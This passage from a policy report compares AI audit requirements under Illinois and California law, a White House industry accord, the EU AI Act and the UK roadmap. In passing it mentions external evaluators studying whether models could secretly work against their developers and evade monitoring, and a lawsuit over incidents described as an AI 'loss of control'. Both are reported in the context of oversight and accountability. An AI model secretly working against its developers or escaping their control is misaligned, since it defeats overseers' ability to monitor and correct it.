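The developer can be fined for failing to have the audit done or for breaking its own framework. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but it could be good evidence that the developer broke its framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

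A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois has to let developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. None appears to meet that test yet.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The first lets auditors seek official recognition. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their competence and submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. They can accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, if it does not depend on the result.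 The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with one set for minimum legal compliance and a more advanced set for safety. The law Newsom signed does not include the commission, though GovBuddy's summary still describes it. The final version calls for working groups to help identify standards and leaves much of the choice of method to the organizations themselves.

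Designated organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. They do not have to publish the results of individual assessments, so a buyer could learn how an assessor works without learning how a particular product performed.

The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. For example, a frontier developer that wanted an outsider to check its compliance with SB 53 would need a registered auditor. A test of whether a model can write malicious code probably would not count unless it was part of a legal compliance check.

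To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of its procedures. It does not have to pass an examination first. Once registered, it must assign competent staff, follow recognized standards where suitable ones exist and keep its evidence for ten years. It cannot audit controls that it materially designed for the client, or assign someone who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. Auditors also cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. A 2025 version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but the final law does not.

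Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the client, which need not publish it. The report has to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. A buyer who obtains the report can therefore learn about limitations that a badge does not show. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register after notice and a chance to respond. AB 1405 sets no penalty for a client whose system does badly in the audit.

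### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, the companies agreed to four kinds of oversight:

1. internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems;
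2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Only the board committee is due to receive the auditor's reports. Signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the agreement, which Trump called morally binding.

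The Accord also does not specify how an auditor should qualify. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, criticized the deal under a headline about a "giant loophole" and the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it, but the question is fair, since "evaluator" could cover a licensed accounting firm, a research non-profit or a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model.

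On 3 December, the government and the companies set two deadlines. According to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could use the month between to learn how each company works, but an auditor who reported in January would have no agreed minimum to report against.

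OpenAI counts its November agreements with four outside evaluators towards the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That study fits the Accord's wording on whether monitoring works as intended. The article mentions no work on biological or chemical threats, which the Accord also covers, so OpenAI may need other assessors for those.

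That same week California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the lawsuit shows that a state can pursue a developer over its safety record before any compulsory audit begins.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a customer-service agent that pays refunds normally would not. Providers of high-risk systems must check that their systems meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. They can often do this check, called a conformity assessment, themselves.

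Under Article 43 of the Act, for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. The main exception is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. There the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonized standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognized for this purpose) or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in those rules, which may also involve a notified body.

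A vendor of a hiring agent in the EU can therefore meet its legal duty without an outside audit. A vendor whose system does need a notified body must get a certificate before selling the system, and the notified body can later suspend or withdraw it. In either case, authorities can demand the technical documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

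None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A hiring agent put on the market before December 2027 would be covered only if the vendor substantially modified it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and change little, even though many changes to an agent are security repairs.

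The amendments also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when the system and the model come from the same provider or corporate group. With some exceptions, the office will also be responsible for these systems' conformity assessments. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would normally supervise another vendor's agent built on the same model.

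Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which include evaluating their models for systemic risk, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests.

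The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one whose safety the developer has already established. The second is when the developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluation results go to the AI Office in a report on the model, and the public may see only a summary.

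### Why the UK started with the auditors' skills

The UK has no general law that requires AI audits. To improve the quality of auditors, the government chose in its September 2025 roadmap to begin by supporting professional certification or registration for individuals. It also considered certifying particular methods, such as a bias audit, and relying on the accreditation of whole firms.

Certifying methods seemed premature because good practice is still changing. A certificate could lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they do not, which could discourage firms from improving it. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client. Certification could be too slow and expensive for small firms. The roadmap cites a survey which found that approval under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying security products, took six months to a year on average.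 Accreditation had a related problem because accreditors still had few standards for judging firms.

The government did not think the field was ready for a regulated profession either. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assurance work requires and a list of the information auditors need from clients. Certification or registration of professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. A separate £11 million fund would pay for new assurance methods.

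This order is sensible for a market where nobody is sure what a competent audit looks like. But a skilled auditor can still be lenient with a paying client, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were, and a voluntary code of ethics does little to prevent this. The roadmap also gives the retailer no new right to see a report or insist on an audit.

### Whose standard the developer has to meet

| Measure | Who must have an outside audit | Criteria | Who may do it | Who sees the result | What can follow from a failure |
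|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework | A competent firm with no financial interest | The public, with redactions | Fines for breaking the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None for audits | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Methods proposed by the assessor | State-designated organizations | No rule on individual results | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
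| California AB 1405 | Nobody | State law and recognized standards | Registered auditors, from 2029 | The client | No penalty for the client under AB 1405 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by promise | The company's own controls | An independent auditor or evaluator | The board committee | A promise to fix the problem |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Some biometric systems and regulated products | The Act's requirements | A notified body | The provider and authorities | No certificate; fines or withdrawal for breaches |
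| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Tests for systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | The AI Office | Possible action under the AI Act |
| UK roadmap | Nobody | Still in development | Anyone | No rule | Nothing |

The Illinois law and the Accord mainly hold a developer to its own promises. Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 10% of the steps in a test on making a dangerous virus, and a rival's framework requires them only at 50%. If both companies' models complete 30%, only the first developer must add safeguards. An auditor under the Illinois law could give both companies a clean report, although the second is taking more risk.

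Auditing a company against its own framework can reward vague promises. A developer that promises to test every new model within seven days can fail the audit by taking eight, while one that promises "timely" testing will probably pass. Illinois reduces this danger by requiring developers to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and explain it. Customers and journalists could then notice if a company replaced "seven days" with "timely" just before an audit.

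The EU's high-risk rules are closer to an outside standard because legislators wrote the requirements, but the provider often judges its own compliance. Illinois has more outside checking but weaker criteria. The public would learn more from a law that combined the EU's stricter criteria with Illinois's outside checking, but legislators would first have to decide, for example, how much help with a dangerous virus an AI system may give.

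### What an AIUC-1 certificate is worth in law

An AIUC-1 certificate does not satisfy any of the duties in the table. The Illinois audit concerns how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, and a certificate for a customer-service agent covers little of that. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. AIUC-1 is not a harmonized standard, even though AIUC's crosswalk matches it to the Act. The hiring agent's vendor could use AIUC-1 test results as evidence in its own conformity assessment, but it would still be responsible for the conclusion.

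California could give AIUC-1 a modest legal role. Under SB 813, an audit under a standard identified through the new process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. If the Government Operations Agency identified AIUC-1 as such a standard, a vendor being sued could offer its audit as evidence that it had been careful. The plaintiff could reply that the audit was lax or covered something else. The certificate would help little if the refund agent lost money through a bank-transfer tool that the vendor had added after the last test.

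An AIUC-1 audit is probably not a "covered AI audit" under AB 1405, because it is meant to check compliance with a private standard, not with state law. A vendor could change that by asking for an audit that checks both. The ban on auditing one's own work would then matter to AIUC if AIUC still helps vendors close gaps before testing their agents. General advice might be acceptable, but an auditor that had designed an agent's refund limits could not audit them.

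The certificate can also have legal effects even without an AI law. A retailer can make it a condition of the contract and end the contract if the certificate lapses. A vendor that advertises an expired certificate, or claims that one agent's certificate covers another, could face a deceptive advertising case, much as TRUSTe did over skipped rechecks.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that the public should not have to rely on developers' accounts of themselves. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, presents it as a safeguard to put in place before a preventable catastrophe happens (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). A legal duty also reaches the companies that most need auditing, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary audit or hire an assessor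 that needs its permission to publish.

California's approach has support from people who want better auditors, whether or not audits become compulsory. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that the state has to assess AI's safety risks because Washington is "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). The audit firm BABL AI backed an early version of AB 1405, according to its own website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). The firm had reason to, since a register could raise its standing and keep out careless rivals. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents large software companies, opposed the bill that August.

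Cost is a common objection to compulsory audits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That figure does not include anyone's time. Large developers can afford this, since $400,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. The expense is more worrying for auditors, who would have to find the money elsewhere or add it to their fees if they wanted to avoid gifts from the companies they audit.

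Regulating auditors is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that running the auditor register in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the cost were still that high and 50 registered auditors split it equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could pay that, but many of the small specialists who are best at testing AI could not.

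The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. British assurance firms already struggle to hire, and the EU's Code of Practice makes an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator. Illinois needs few auditors because few companies are large enough to be covered by its law. But each auditor has to understand frontier models and have no financial interest in the client, and the organizations closest to meeting both requirements already work for several developers. If Illinois, other states and the Accord all rely on the same few organizations in 2028, some audits will be superficial.

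Governments, like companies, worry that audit criteria are immature. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were not ready, Orrick reports, and the UK held back from certifying audit methods for a similar reason. This is a good argument against requiring every vendor to buy an AIUC-1 audit now, because the law would lock in a young private standard with no pass mark for most behaviour. The argument is weaker against Illinois's law, because auditors there can already check whether a company did what it promised, and other auditors and legislators will be able to learn from each published report which methods worked.

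Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. Newsom and major AI companies want Congress to set national standards, according to MLex (2026), which expects other states to follow California next year while federal legislation is stalled. Several different state audits could cost a developer a lot without giving the public much more information than one would. To limit duplication, California's SB 813 encourages the reuse of audits done for similar requirements, and the Illinois law accepts an equivalent federal audit.
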